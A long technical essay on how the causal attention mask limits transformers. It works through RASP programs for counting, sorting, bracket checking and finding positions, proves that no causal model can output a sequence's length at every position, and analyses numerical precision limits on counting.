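`shift_by` moves a sequence by a given number of places. Shifting "hey" right by one gives [nothing, h, e], which only requires each position to read the one before it. Shifting it left by one gives [e, y, nothing] without the mask and [nothing, nothing, nothing] with it, because the mask stops each position from reading the one after it.

### Counting the results of an earlier count

`make_count_less_freq(2)` computes the histogram, then counts the tokens whose histogram value is at most 2. Its description uses "fewer than", but the code uses "at most". In the input below, the two "b"s and the "c" qualify, so the right answer is 3.

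| | a | a | a | b | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram, bidirectional | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Histogram, causal mask | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Masked value at most 2? | T | T | F | T | T | T |
| Final output, causal mask | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The last position can attend to all six tokens, but the first two "a"s still have the histogram values 1 and 2, which they computed before the third "a" appeared. The program wrongly includes them and returns 5.

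Weiss and colleagues' double histogram, which counts the distinct tokens that occur as often as the token at each position, has the same problem. On "hello" it returns [1, 2, 3, 0, 4] instead of [3, 3, 1, 1, 3]. The "o" should get 3, for "h", "e" and "o", but the program also counts the first "l", whose histogram value is still 1. The second "l" gets 0 because its histogram value is 2 and the program counts only first occurrences, all of which have the value 1.

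A causal transformer can still solve the first of these tasks at the last position if the programmer knows the alphabet in advance. One attention layer can produce a separate running count for each letter, and at the last position these counts are the totals, 3, 2 and 1. The feed-forward network then adds up the totals that are at most 2, which gives 2 + 1 = 3. This works because the last position computes every total itself instead of using unfinished counts from earlier positions.

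### Sorting keeps only the new maximums

DeepMind's `make_sort_unique` is the sort program without the tie-breaking, so it works only for numbers without duplicates. A number's target position is again the count of smaller numbers:

| Run on [2, 4, 3, 1] | Target positions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | [1, 3, 2, 0] | [1, 2, 3, 4] |
| Causal mask | [0, 1, 1, 0] | [2, 4, nothing, nothing] |
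| Causal mask, true targets supplied | [1, 3, 2, 0] | [nothing, 2, 3, 4] |

Under the mask, the program counts only the smaller numbers that came earlier. For the 3, that is just the 2, so its target is 1. The 4 also has target 1, and the 2 and the 1 both have target 0. No number has target 2 or 3, so the last two places stay empty.

The two clashes do not appear in the output. Position 0 should receive both the 2 and the 1, but it cannot read the 1, which comes later. Similarly, position 1 receives the 4 but cannot read the 3.

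For any input, the masked program keeps each new maximum in place and leaves the other positions empty. A number at index i has at most i numbers before it, so its masked target is never greater than i, and it would have to stay in place or move left. But the mask lets information move only to the right, so a number appears in the output only if its target is its own index, which happens when all the numbers before it are smaller. The program therefore sorts a list correctly only if the list is already in order.

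As with reverse, supplying the correct intermediate values helps but does not fully correct the output. Given the true targets, the program leaves only the first place empty, because the 1 that belongs there is at the end of the input.

### The bracket checker judges every prefix

One of the programs in Weiss and colleagues' paper becomes more informative under the mask. It checks round and curly brackets separately, so it accepts "({)}" even though the pairs overlap. It treats an input as balanced if no prefix has more closing than opening brackets of either type, and the whole input has as many closing as opening brackets of each type.

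The program computes a running balance for each type, as `make_pair_balance` does, so the mask does not affect this step. It then averages over the whole input to check whether a balance was ever negative, and reads the final balances from position `length - 1`.

With the mask, the average covers only the input so far. The computed length is also too small, but here that helps. `length - 1` is now the current position's own index, so each position reads its own balances instead of the final ones. Both steps stop at the current token, and the program gives a correct verdict on the input up to that point:

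| | ( | ) | { | ) | } |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round balance | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/5 |
| Curly balance | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Negative so far? | F | F | F | T | T |
| Both zero here? | F | T | F | F | F |
| Output, causal mask | F | T | F | F | F |
| Output, bidirectional | F | F | F | F | F |

Only one of the five prefixes, "()", is balanced, and the masked program returns true only for that prefix. The bidirectional program returns the result for the complete input at all five positions.

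Weiss and colleagues also study a task in which the model labels every prefix as balanced, illegal, or unfinished (legal but not yet balanced). For a single type of bracket, the masked checker already computes everything this task requires. A prefix is illegal if the balance has ever been negative. Otherwise, it is balanced if the current balance is zero and unfinished if it is not. The prefixes of "()())" are therefore unfinished, balanced, unfinished, balanced and illegal, which matches the example in the paper.

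### Finding positions without positional encodings

The masked length program tells each token where it is, but RASP already provides `indices`, and the program even uses them to mark position 0. A BOS token makes this unnecessary, because the model can recognise it by its content:

```
position = 1 / aggregate(select_all, indicator(tokens == "§")) - 1
```

For the input "§hey", where § is the BOS token, the masked averages are [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4] and the result is [0, 1, 2, 3]. One causal attention head and a feed-forward network can therefore number the tokens without positional encoding.

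Without the mask, all four averages are 1/4, so the program returns 3, the length of "hey", at every token. So with no positional encodings, this program returns the sequence length at every token under bidirectional attention and each token's position under causal attention.

Without positional encodings, bidirectional attention cannot determine token positions because it ignores order. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) notes that causal attention depends on order even without these encodings. Moving a token changes which positions can attend to it.

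In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues tested whether trained models use this. They trained causal language models without positional encodings and with each of three kinds, then compared their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity on a large collection of English text was 13.10 without encodings, 13.05 with a learned vector per position, 12.93 with sine and cosine waves, and 12.51 with ALiBi, which lowers the attention scores of more distant tokens. The model without encodings predicted slightly worse than the others, and its gaps to the sine-and-cosine and ALiBi models were larger at smaller sizes.

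Haviv and colleagues trained bidirectional models to recover hidden words. The model without positional encodings did much worse, with a perplexity of 147, compared with about 4 for models with any of the three kinds of encoding.

They also trained small networks, called probes, to predict each token's position from the causal model's internal vectors. In the model without encodings, the probe did no better than chance at the first layer. The position became readable within four layers, and by the middle of the network the probe did about as well as on a model with learned position vectors. Its predictions were more accurate near the start of the text. The masked length program would produce the same pattern, since 1/10 and 1/11 are much further apart than 1/500 and 1/501.

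In another test, shuffling the tokens before the one the model had to predict raised the average loss from about 4 to about 11. The model therefore relied on the order of the earlier tokens, although the result does not show that it used their exact positions.

Haviv and colleagues conjecture that causal attention lets the model work out how many tokens precede each position. Their probes show that the vectors contain the position, but they don't show how the model computes it, and the model may not be running anything like the masked length program.

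Some of this information is present even without training. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a causal model with fixed random weights. Its inputs were random vectors that contained no information about position. A probe could still estimate the positions, and its error was smaller when the model had more layers.

The paper's title attributes this to the variance of self-attention, which depends on position in a simple case. If a head averages k independent random values with the same variance, the average has 1/k of that variance. Under the mask, k is 1 at the first position, 2 at the second and so on, so the outputs vary less at later positions. A later layer could estimate the position from this variation, without a BOS token.

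The full title of *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* mentions another clue to position, the similarity of nearby embeddings. Evenly weighted averages also have this property. The average at position 10 includes every value in the average at position 9 plus one new one, so the two are usually close.

All of these methods need some difference between the tokens. Consider "aaaa" without a BOS token or positional encodings. The first position attends only to itself and receives the value for "a". Each later position averages identical values and receives the same result. The feed-forward network applies the same function at every position, so the four vectors stay identical through every layer. Adding a BOS token at the start is enough to make them differ, because under uniform attention its weight is 1/2 at the first "a", 1/3 at the second, 1/4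 at the third and 1/5 at the fourth.

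## Why no causal transformer can give the length at every position

When a causal transformer processes "ab", its output at "b" cannot depend on later tokens. The length is 2 if the input ends there and 3 if a "c" follows. The model produces the same output at "b" in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

### The proof

The argument rests on a property of the causal mask that Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *ENTP*, prove in a few lines. With positions numbered from 0, it reads:

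```
output at i on (x0, x1, ..., xn-1)  =  output at i on (x0, x1, ..., xi)
```

In other words, cutting off everything after position i leaves the output at i unchanged.

The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, the vector at position i combines the token at i with the positional encoding for i, so no later token affects it. If each vector entering a layer depends only on the tokens up to its own position, the same is true of each vector leaving it. A head at position i takes its query from position i and its keys and values from positions 0 to i, and none of these vectors depends on a token after i. The softmax divides by a sum over the same positions, so the weighted average doesn't depend on later tokens either. The feed-forward network then uses only the vector at i. The model's output at position i therefore doesn't depend on any token after i.

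The proof holds for any number of layers, vector width and numerical precision, even if the feed-forward networks can compute any function. It also holds however the model is trained, because training only chooses the weights and the proof covers every choice. If the model uses random numbers, its output at "b" may vary from run to run, but the probability of each output is the same for "ab" and "abc".

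The same reasoning applies to masked RASP programs. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) use RASP-L, a restricted causal version of the language, in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* They note that every intermediate variable in RASP-L is causal because every operation is.

To find out whether the mask rules out some other task, look for two inputs that start the same way but need different outputs within the shared part:

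| Task | Two inputs | Outputs needed at position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "ab", "abc" | 2 and 3 |
| Total number of "l"s | "he", "hel" | 0 and 1 |
| Reversal in place | "ab", "ac" | "b" and "c" |
| Sorting in place | "cb", "ca" | "b" and "a" |

For reversal and sorting, the two inputs have the same length, so supplying the true length did not fix the reverse program. No such pair exists for a running count, because the tokens so far determine the count.

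A causal model can give the correct length at no more than 5 of the 15 positions in the inputs "h", "he", "hel", "hell" and "hello". Each input is the start of the next, so the model gives the same answer at a given position for every input that reaches it, and that answer is right for at most one length. For a similar set with one input of each length up to 100, the limit is 100 out of 5,050 positions, or about 2%. The masked length program reaches this limit because it is right at the last position of every input.

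### Missing information and missing computing power

Ewer and colleagues also study a model that illustrates the difference between these two limits. It is an encoder that generates text by restarting its computation for each new token, with bidirectional attention over all the text so far. It does far more computation than a decoder, but at "b" it still receives only "ab", so it cannot give the total length there either.

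The extra computation helps with other tasks. In Count3, the model counts the pairs of numbers so far whose sum with the current number is divisible by n, the number of tokens so far, and outputs that count modulo n. The prefix determines the answer at every position, so the proof above doesn't rule the task out. Yet in experiments with sequences of 64 numbers, small decoders failed to learn it and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and GPT-4o struggled too, while the encoder learned it almost perfectly.

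Ewer and colleagues argue that a decoder of fixed width would need a number of layers that grows at least in proportion to the input length to solve Count3. Their argument depends on a conjecture about how much time or memory any algorithm for the task requires. They also show that a decoder could solve Count3 by writing out intermediate results first. But a causal model at "b" cannot determine whether the input continues with a "c", whatever it writes or computes there.

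### Leaks outside the attention mask

The proof requires every part of the model to be causal, and masking the attention doesn't always ensure this. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with several, called experts, and sends each token to only some of them. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) compares two ways of assigning tokens to experts. If experts are selected for each token using only that token's vector, the layer stays causal. If the highest-scoring tokens are selected for each expert, the selection depends on the whole sequence, including later tokens.

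For example, suppose an expert processes the two highest-scoring tokens, and "a", "b" and "c" score 1, 2 and 3. In "ab" it processes both tokens, but in "abc" it processes only "b" and "c". The vector at "a" then differs between the two inputs, and a later layer can use this difference.

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that trained models use such leaks. In a model with nine such layers, where each token goes to an average of 2 of 16 experts, the choices could in theory carry more than 50 bits per token. When the experts of a two-billion-parameter model chose from chunks of 512 tokens, its training loss dropped abnormally. Shuffling the tokens before the experts chose removed the drop, which suggests that the model had been using information about upcoming tokens. This is a defect in a language model, because those tokens don't exist yet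 when it generates text.

### Where the length can become available

Apart from causality, the proof assumes that the answer belongs at every input position, that the input is just the text, given once, and that the positional encoding at i is the same for every length. Dropping any of these assumptions makes the length available somewhere:

| Change | Input | Where the model can output 5 |
|---|---|---|
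| Read only the last token | hello | at "o" |
| Add a separator and output tokens | hello> | at ">" and afterwards |
| State the length first | 5:hello | at every token |
| Use an encoding that contains i/n | hello | at every letter after the first |
| Make the prompt bidirectional | hello> | at every token |
| Give the input twice | hello>hello | from ">" onwards |

The fifth row counts only the letters before ">", which the model can identify by their content.

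### Answering after the input

Reading only the last token requires nothing extra and removes the problem for many theoretical constructions. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) presents a four-layer transformer that determines whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. It works with or without the causal mask because only the last token needs to use attention. The construction needs the logarithm of the string's length n, which the positional encoding can supply at the last position because that position's number, counting from 1, is n.

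Practical systems make the same adjustment. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026), the classifier for decoders reads the last non-padding token.

The last token can be unreliable for other kinds of information, though. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) studies embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text so that a computer can compare it with others. On a set of artificial sentences, the last token's vector worked well, but it performed poorly after the researchers appended one random token to each sentence. The vector seems to depend too much on the words near the end, even though the mask allows it to use every word in the sentence.

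If the output comes after the input and a separator, the model can read the whole input before it answers. Zhou and colleagues use this format throughout, so a sorting problem looks like "4 12 3 7 > 3 4 7 12". The first output must be the smallest number, which the model can't compute at the first input position but can at ">", where it has access to the whole list. This format requires extra tokens and generation steps. For "hello", the model has to generate one number to give the length once, or five to repeat it for every letter.

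A model that generates text one token at a time rarely needs to know the length of a sequence before the sequence ends. At the "h" in "hello", it has to predict the next letter, not the length of the word. By the time someone asks how many letters the word has, all of them are earlier tokens. Sometimes a number has to come first, as in the heading "Five reasons to learn Latin", but then the model can choose the number and write a list to match.

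Ewer and colleagues point out that the mask still limits the vectors at early positions to earlier tokens when the model is predicting token n + 1 and could in principle use all n. Decoders use the mask because it lets them store the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuse them. With a fixed model size, a decoder then takes time proportional to n to generate one more token, and n² for the whole text. An encoder that recomputes everything takes time proportional to n² for each token and n³ for the whole text.

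### Supplying the length

If the prompt is "5:hello", every later position can attend to the "5" and copy it. The proof no longer applies because "2:ab" and "3:abc" differ at their first token. But someone has to count the letters beforehand, and if they write "6:hello", the model will copy the wrong number. The stated length also doesn't determine how many "l"s there are.

A prompt can determine the length of the output without stating it. In Zhou and colleagues' counting task, the correct output for the prompt "2 5 >" is the numbers from 2 to 5. The model can compute that there will be 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 numbers before it writes the first one.

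Positional encodings can supply the length too. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, use the fraction i/n in an encoder that recognises strings with an odd number of 1s. With this encoding, the "b" at position 1 receives 1/2 in "ab" and 1/3 in "abc", so even a causal model can distinguish the two inputs there. (Their n also counts a special token at the front, which these fractions leave out.)

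Their encoder also computes 1/n the way RASP's length program does, by averaging a mark on the special token over the whole input. Like BERT, it reads its answer at this token, which comes first, so it would not work under the causal mask.

Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, object that i/n has to be reset whenever the length changes. They show that with bidirectional attention, one layer can compute any function f of the length from an encoding that does not depend on n. Counting positions from 1, the encoding is

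```
p(1) = f(1)
p(i) = i · f(i) - (i - 1) · f(i - 1)     for i ≥ 2
```

When we add up these values, everything cancels except n · f(n), so averaging them with equal weights gives f(n). To get the length, we set f(n) = n, which makes the encoding the odd numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The average over "hello" is (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9) / 5 = 5. This program computes the length without a marked position or a reciprocal. Under the causal mask the averages are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so this program, like all the others, returns each token's position.

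Definitions of a "causal transformer" differ on whether the positional encoding can depend on the sequence length n. Zhou and colleagues' formal definition allows any encoding computable from the position i and n, so a model that satisfies it could have the length at every position. The models in their main experiments, however, learned one vector per position.

An encoding that depends on n is awkward for text generation, where n grows with every token. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) discusses a version used in practice. Many language models use rotary encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the position. To handle texts longer than the training length L, one method rescales the angles by a factor of max(1, n/L), where n is the current length. Up to length L, the factor is always 1, so the encodings don't depend on n. Beyond L, the factor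 changes with every new token, and so do the encodings of all earlier tokens.

When the factor changes, keys that the model stored after rotating them are out of date. Peng and colleagues recommend storing the keys before the rotation and rotating them again whenever the factor changes. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) mentions fixing the factor for a whole session instead, but then the factor no longer changes with the length.

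### Removing part of the mask

A prefix language model uses bidirectional attention within the prompt and causal attention for the text it generates. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) traces this design to a model called T5. If the prompt is "hello", the original length program can return 5 at all five letters, and the programs for reversing and sorting also work. But the length of the model's answer still can't be computed at those positions.

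Prefix attention makes stored results harder to reuse. A chatbot often begins every conversation with the same instructions, and a causal model can process these once and reuse the results. If the whole prompt is bidirectional, the user's message changes the vectors of the instructions, so the model has to process them again. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) avoids this by dividing the prompt into segments, with bidirectional attention inside each segment but none to later segments. If "hello" and "you" are separate segments, the model can compute the length of "hello" (5) at every letter, but the total length (8) only at the letters of "you".

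Access to more of the input doesn't always improve a trained model. *Project Ariadne* (2026) compared causal attention with bidirectional attention over the prompt in a model that plans how to synthesise chemical compounds. In a 24-layer version, top-10 accuracy for one type of prompt was 42.5% with causal attention and 29.4% with a bidirectional prompt. Ewer and colleagues also tried prefix attention on Count3, where it did slightly better than a fully causal decoder but still failed.

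A much smaller change to the mask would be enough to compute the length. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lets only the BOS token attend to the whole prompt, and only in one layer. Every other token keeps its causal mask but can read the BOS token in later layers. The paper does not apply this to counting, but a length program is easy to write with it. On "§hello", the BOS token § attends equally to all six tokens. Averaging a value that is 1 at § and 0 elsewhere gives 1/6, from which § computes 6 − 1 = 5. In the next layer, each letter copies the 5 from §. The same method can count the "l"s. Reversal is harder, because the single vector at § would have to carry the whole word.

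The change adds one row of attention scores, so the extra computation grows with n, while the layer's total computation already grows with n². It requires no training. Zhu and colleagues report that average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting for four models that process images and text. The BOS token receives information before generation starts, so that information covers the prompt but not the answer.

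Other researchers remove the mask from an existing decoder entirely. *DMRetriever* (2025), a family of models for searching documents about disasters, replaces the causal mask with all 1s, then trains the model to recover hidden tokens so that it learns to use later context. *dQwen3.5* (2026) starts from models in which only a quarter of the sequence-processing layers use attention, and it leaves the recurrent layers causal. Even one bidirectional attention layer would be enough to compute the length at every position.

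Kuiper and Bagheri (2026), in *BYOD*, converted four decoders with seven to nine billion parameters, each in three to four hours on a single GPU. Their test is much like the comparison of "ab" and "abc". The model had to fill in a hidden word, and the answer appeared only later in the text. Adding the later word could not change a causal model's prediction for the hidden word, but it changed the prediction every time in all four converted models.

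The converted Gemma and Ministral models used the information correctly, copying the word in 100% of cases, while Llama did so in 90% and Qwen in only 20%. The conversion also lowered average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 10 to 23 percentage points. The mask may not be the only reason, because the converted models also generate text differently, filling in several hidden positions at a time.

*PreDiff-LM* (2026) makes only the text being generated bidirectional and keeps the prompt causal, on the hypothesis that the pretrained weights work best under the mask they were trained with. The proof therefore still applies to tokens in the prompt.

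### Giving the input twice

Repeating the input gives a causal model a similar benefit without changing the mask. In "hello>hello", every position after the separator can attend to the whole first copy. At each letter of the second copy, the model can count the five letters before ">" or look up the letter it needs to reverse the word, so it can output "olleh" across those positions. Positions in the first copy still can't attend to later tokens.

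The separator between the two copies of the input matters. Without it, "aa" given twice becomes "aaaa", and "aaa" given twice becomes "aaaaaa". The fourth "a" is in the second copy in both cases, but the correct output there is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. The tokens up to and including that position are "aaaa" in both cases, so by the same proof, a causal transformer can't give the correct output for both.

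Springer and colleagues use repetition to improve embeddings. In their example, a causal model produces the same vectors for "She loves summer" in "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings", which makes the two sentences look too similar. Their prompt asks the model to rewrite a sentence, gives the sentence, and then gives it again as the rewritten version. They take the vectors only from the second copy.

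"Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings" gave a model each sentence twice, so that early words in the second copy could carry information about later ones. A test of this compared sentences with identical first halves, using only the vectors of the first half in the second copy. These vectors usually showed which sentence was closer in meaning, so the information must have come from the second half. On a standard set of embedding tasks, repetition improved results by over 9% without further training and by about 0.7% after fine-tuning.

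In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested the effect of repeating the whole prompt on seven models available in early 2025. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly reduced it. The largest reported gain was on a task that involves counting. When asked for the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21% of the time with a single prompt and 97% with a repeated one. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length as the repeated one did not help.

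In that task the question comes after the list, so the model can't use it to process the names until the second pass. With step-by-step reasoning, the benefit mostly disappeared (5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties). Leviathan and colleagues expected this because reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt.

*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no gain from repeating only the question. This is consistent with the other results, because the passage that contains the answer still appears only once, so its early words still cannot attend to the later ones.

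Repeating the input roughly doubles the number of tokens to process and store. Under the causal mask, "hello" has 15 pairs of positions that can interact, and "hello>hello" has 66. Bidirectional attention on a single copy uses 25 pairs. Leviathan and colleagues measured no increase in response time in most cases, because models process the prompt in parallel, but very long prompts took longer on Anthropic's models.

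### Predicting a length

The proof shows that no causal model can give the exact length at every position for every possible input, but a model can still guess correctly on some inputs. For example, if every input in a collection has five letters, a model that outputs 5 at every position is always right, though it would be wrong on a six-letter input.

More generally, a model's chance of giving the right length at any position is at most the probability of the most likely length, given the tokens so far. Suppose the input ends after each token with probability 1/10, whatever the tokens are. After i tokens, the most likely length is i, but this is right only 10% of the time. The average length is i + 9, so a model trained to minimize squared error would output that instead. Real texts contain better clues, such as a greeting that suggests a short email. If researchers can read a likely final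 length from an early token's vector, they have found a prediction based on the tokens so far.

The length of a model's own answer is a special case. If the model always picks the most likely next token, the prompt fully determines the answer, so the information needed to predict its exact length is available from the start. But to use that information in general, the model would have to work out in one pass what it otherwise computes over many steps. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, the length also depends on random choices it hasn't made yet.

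## How large a count can get before it fails

A causal model can attend to every token at the last position, so the length program returns the right answer there for any n if its calculations are exact. A real network's calculations are inexact, so the answer becomes wrong once n is large enough. How large depends on the number format, the feed-forward network and the attention scores.

### Rounding 1/n

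Two neighbouring lengths produce the averages 1/n and 1/(n + 1). The difference between them is

```
1/n - 1/(n + 1) = 1 / (n(n + 1))
```

which is about 0.009 for n = 10 and only 0.000001 for n = 1,000.

Language models usually run in a 16-bit number format, most commonly bfloat16, which has 8 significant binary digits, or float16, which has 11. For lengths from 129 to 256, the average lies between 1/256 and 1/128, where consecutive bfloat16 numbers are 1/32,768 apart. The averages for lengths n and n + 1 differ by 1/(n(n + 1)), which first drops below that spacing at n = 181. In float16, the spacing for lengths from 1,025 to 2,048 is 1/2,097,152, and the limit is n = 1,448. With p significant binary digits, the limit is about 2^(p − 1/2).

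Two averages can be closer than the spacing and still round to different numbers, so the first real error comes slightly later:

| Format | Gap falls below the spacing at | First two lengths that round to the same number |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 181 | 190 and 191 |
| float16 | 1,448 | 1,464 and 1,465 |

From there it gets worse quickly. In bfloat16, all eight lengths from 997 to 1,004 give the same number.

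Hardware often multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds up the products in 32 bits, which helps with the sum in the softmax. A sum of ones in bfloat16 would get stuck at 256, because bfloat16 can't represent 257 and rounds it back down. In 32 bits the sum is exact up to about 16.8 million. But if the model then stores 1/n in bfloat16, the lengths 190 and 191 still become identical. To avoid this, it would have to keep 1/n in 32 bits until it takes the reciprocal to recover n. Even then, it could store every whole number only up to 256 in bfloat16 or 2,048 in float16. The method that reads the last position's index has the same limit on whole numbers, although it uses no reciprocal.

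Several stored numbers can distinguish more lengths than one can. Suppose the head also carries a value of 5 at position 0, so that it outputs 5/n as well as 1/n. In bfloat16, 1/190 and 1/191 round to the same number, but 5/190 and 5/191 round to different numbers, so the pair of outputs separates the two lengths. This works only if the model has not already rounded the attention weight. If it has, it multiplies 5 by the same number for both lengths.

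Rounding is much less of a problem for a small count in a long text. These formats keep a fixed number of significant digits, so a bfloat16 number within the format's range is off by at most 0.4%, however small it is. To count the "l"s, the model divides c/n by 1/n, and the quotient is off by at most about 0.8%. For any count up to about 60, that error is less than one half, even if the text has a million characters.

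### Inverting 1/n

The feed-forward network has to turn 1/n into n, which means computing the function 1/x. Its neurons are often ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A single hidden layer of ReLUs computes a function made of straight pieces, and each neuron can add one bend. Because 1/x is curved, the network needs more neurons to approximate it over a longer range.

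The bucket lookup in Tracr (Lindner and colleagues) needs two ReLUs for each steep step between buckets, so a maximum length of L takes about 2L neurons. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar construction with four ReLUs for each possible count. For counts up to 10,000, Tracr's lookup needs about 20,000 neurons and the other construction needs about 40,000.

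Yehudai and colleagues also state that the number of neurons has to grow in proportion to n, but their proof contains an error, and far fewer are enough. The output only has to be within one half of the right count, so one straight piece can serve many counts. For example, take the line

```
y = 180.4 - 8100x
```

For a count of 85, x is 1/85 and y is 85.1. For a count of 95, y is 95.1. After rounding, the line is right for every count from 82 to 99. More generally, the straight line between the points for counts a and b rises above the curve by at most (√b − √a)². Lowering the line by half that amount halves the largest error, so one piece can reach from a to b as long as √b − √a is slightly less than 1. The pieces therefore run roughly from one square number to the next, and counting to n takes about √n of them, or 100 for n = 10,000. (The proof assumes that a piece can never span more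 than about three counts. Near a count of k, the inequality it uses actually allows about 2√k.)

So the network needs fairly few neurons, but their weights must produce a curve with a slope of about n² near a count of n. At a count of 10,000, an input error of one hundred-millionth changes the output by 1. The rounding problem came from the same narrow gap between the inputs for neighboring counts, and adding neurons doesn't widen that gap.

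### Counting without a reciprocal

Shaffy and colleagues analyse a head that avoids the reciprocal by giving most of its attention to a boundary token, which plays the part of the BOS token here. Let this token have γ times the weight of an ordinary one. If c of the n ordinary tokens are spaces, the spaces together receive c/(n + γ) of the attention. When γ is much larger than n, this is nearly c/γ, so a fixed multiplication by γ almost recovers the count:

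```
γ · c/(n + γ)  =  c - c·n/(n + γ)
```

The last term is the error. γ has to be about 20,000 to keep it below one half for texts of up to 100 tokens, and those 100 tokens then together receive half a percent of the attention. In general γ grows as 2n², so the slope of n² is now in the multiplication instead of the feed-forward network.

The size of the weights this requires depends on layer normalization, a step that rescales each vector to a fixed length and is usually followed by a learned adjustment. Shaffy and colleagues prove how the largest vector in the model must grow with the maximum length L when a single linear formula reads out the count:

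| Normalization | Growth of the largest vector |
|---|---|
| None | L |
| After attention, fixed | L^(3/2) |
| After attention, learned adjustment | L^(3/4) |
| Before attention, fixed | No size is enough beyond a certain L |
| Before attention, learned adjustment | L |

Normalization after attention discards the vector's length, but this need not make counting harder, because the count also affects the vector's direction, which changes more evenly. If the spaces contribute a tenth as much as the boundary token, the softmax divides by 10% more than it would without them, while normalization divides by only 0.5% more. The limit in the fourth row comes from the bounded attention scores, and learned query and key projections remove that limit.

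In trained models of this kind, both without normalization and with fixed normalization after attention, the maximum length grew with the permitted vector size about as predicted. With learned normalization, the models counted at least ten times as far as either at vector sizes of 100 and more, but the maximum length grew more slowly than predicted, and at the largest sizes the training method limited it.

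Language models don't output a number on a scale. They compute a score for each possible token and pick the highest, so the reciprocal may never be necessary. Adapting a formula from Shaffy and colleagues, let x be the average that the head outputs, and give each count c the score

```
2x/c - 1/c²  =  x² - (x - 1/c)²
```

The score is highest for the count c whose reciprocal is closest to x. With x = 1/3, 3 scores highest at 0.111, compared with 0.083 for 2 and 0.104 for 4. No weight has to be large, but the model must store a separate output vector for every count. The gap between the top two scores also shrinks very fast as the count grows, and is only 0.00000001 between 100 and 101.

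The classifiers that Shaffy and colleagues trained had the same problem, although their heads weighted the tokens differently. The smallest winning margin fell from about 10⁻³ for a maximum length of 100 to 10⁻⁶ for 1,000, and only one of three training runs succeeded at 1,000. Training also failed without a learned factor that multiplied all the scores.

### Leakage to unselected tokens

Counting the "l"s with a selector has a further problem that the length program does not have. Because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, each unselected token adds exp(−g) to the count, where g is the gap between the scores of selected and unselected tokens. Tracr's gap of 100 makes this negligible, but trained models may have much smaller gaps. Here is the result for two "l"s and a gap of 10:

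| Other tokens | Their share of the attention | Computed count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 2.05 |
| 10,000 | 13% | 2.45 |
| 20,000 | 23% | 2.91 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 6.54 |

Each unselected token has 1/22,026 of the weight of an "l", so after about 11,000 of them the count rounds to 3. With a gap of 5, the count fails after 74 unselected tokens. For m unselected tokens, the gap must be at least ln(2m). Ten times as many tokens raise that minimum by only 2.3, and a million tokens require a gap of 14.5.

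But the gap can't grow with the text if the scores have a fixed range. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that every attention weight then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It also proves that this happens in any head that attends to the whole input if the set of possible input vectors is finite. In the paper's experiments, a head was trained on sets of at most 16 items, and its attention drifted towards an even spread on larger sets.

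The length program needs an even spread, so this result does not harm it. For a selective count, the model could correct for the leak if n were available, because subtracting n · exp(−g) leaves the true count multiplied by a constant. This correction works only if every unselected token leaks by the same amount, but tokens with similar vectors leak more than others.

Yehudai and colleagues calculate the effect of this similarity. They scale the token vectors to length 1 and let the attention score be T times the dot product of two vectors. A token scores T with itself, and at most T · J with any other token, where J is the largest dot product between two different tokens. The gap is therefore at least T(1 − J), and a correct count is guaranteed if

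```
T ≥ ln(2n) / (1 - J)
```

For 10,000 tokens, T has to be 9.9 if all the vectors are perpendicular (J = 0) and 19.8 if J = 0.5.

### Vector width and vocabulary size

Vectors with d numbers can point in at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Yehudai and colleagues ask how this limit affects counting when the vocabulary has m different tokens. In their main task, the model must output how many times the last token occurs in the input.

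If d is at least m, each token can have its own dimension. An evenly spread head then outputs the share of every token at once, a complete histogram, and the feed-forward network picks out the entry for the last token. (Yehudai and colleagues write the histogram as a sum. With softmax it is an average, so the network also has to multiply by n.)

With fewer dimensions than distinct tokens, the histogram mixes the counts of different tokens. Suppose d = 2 and the vectors for "a", "b", "c" and "d" are arrows pointing right, up, left and down. The first two arrows cancel in both "aca" and "bda". The inputs have the same length, last token and average, so nothing after the attention layer can distinguish them, even though "a" occurs twice in the first and once in the second.

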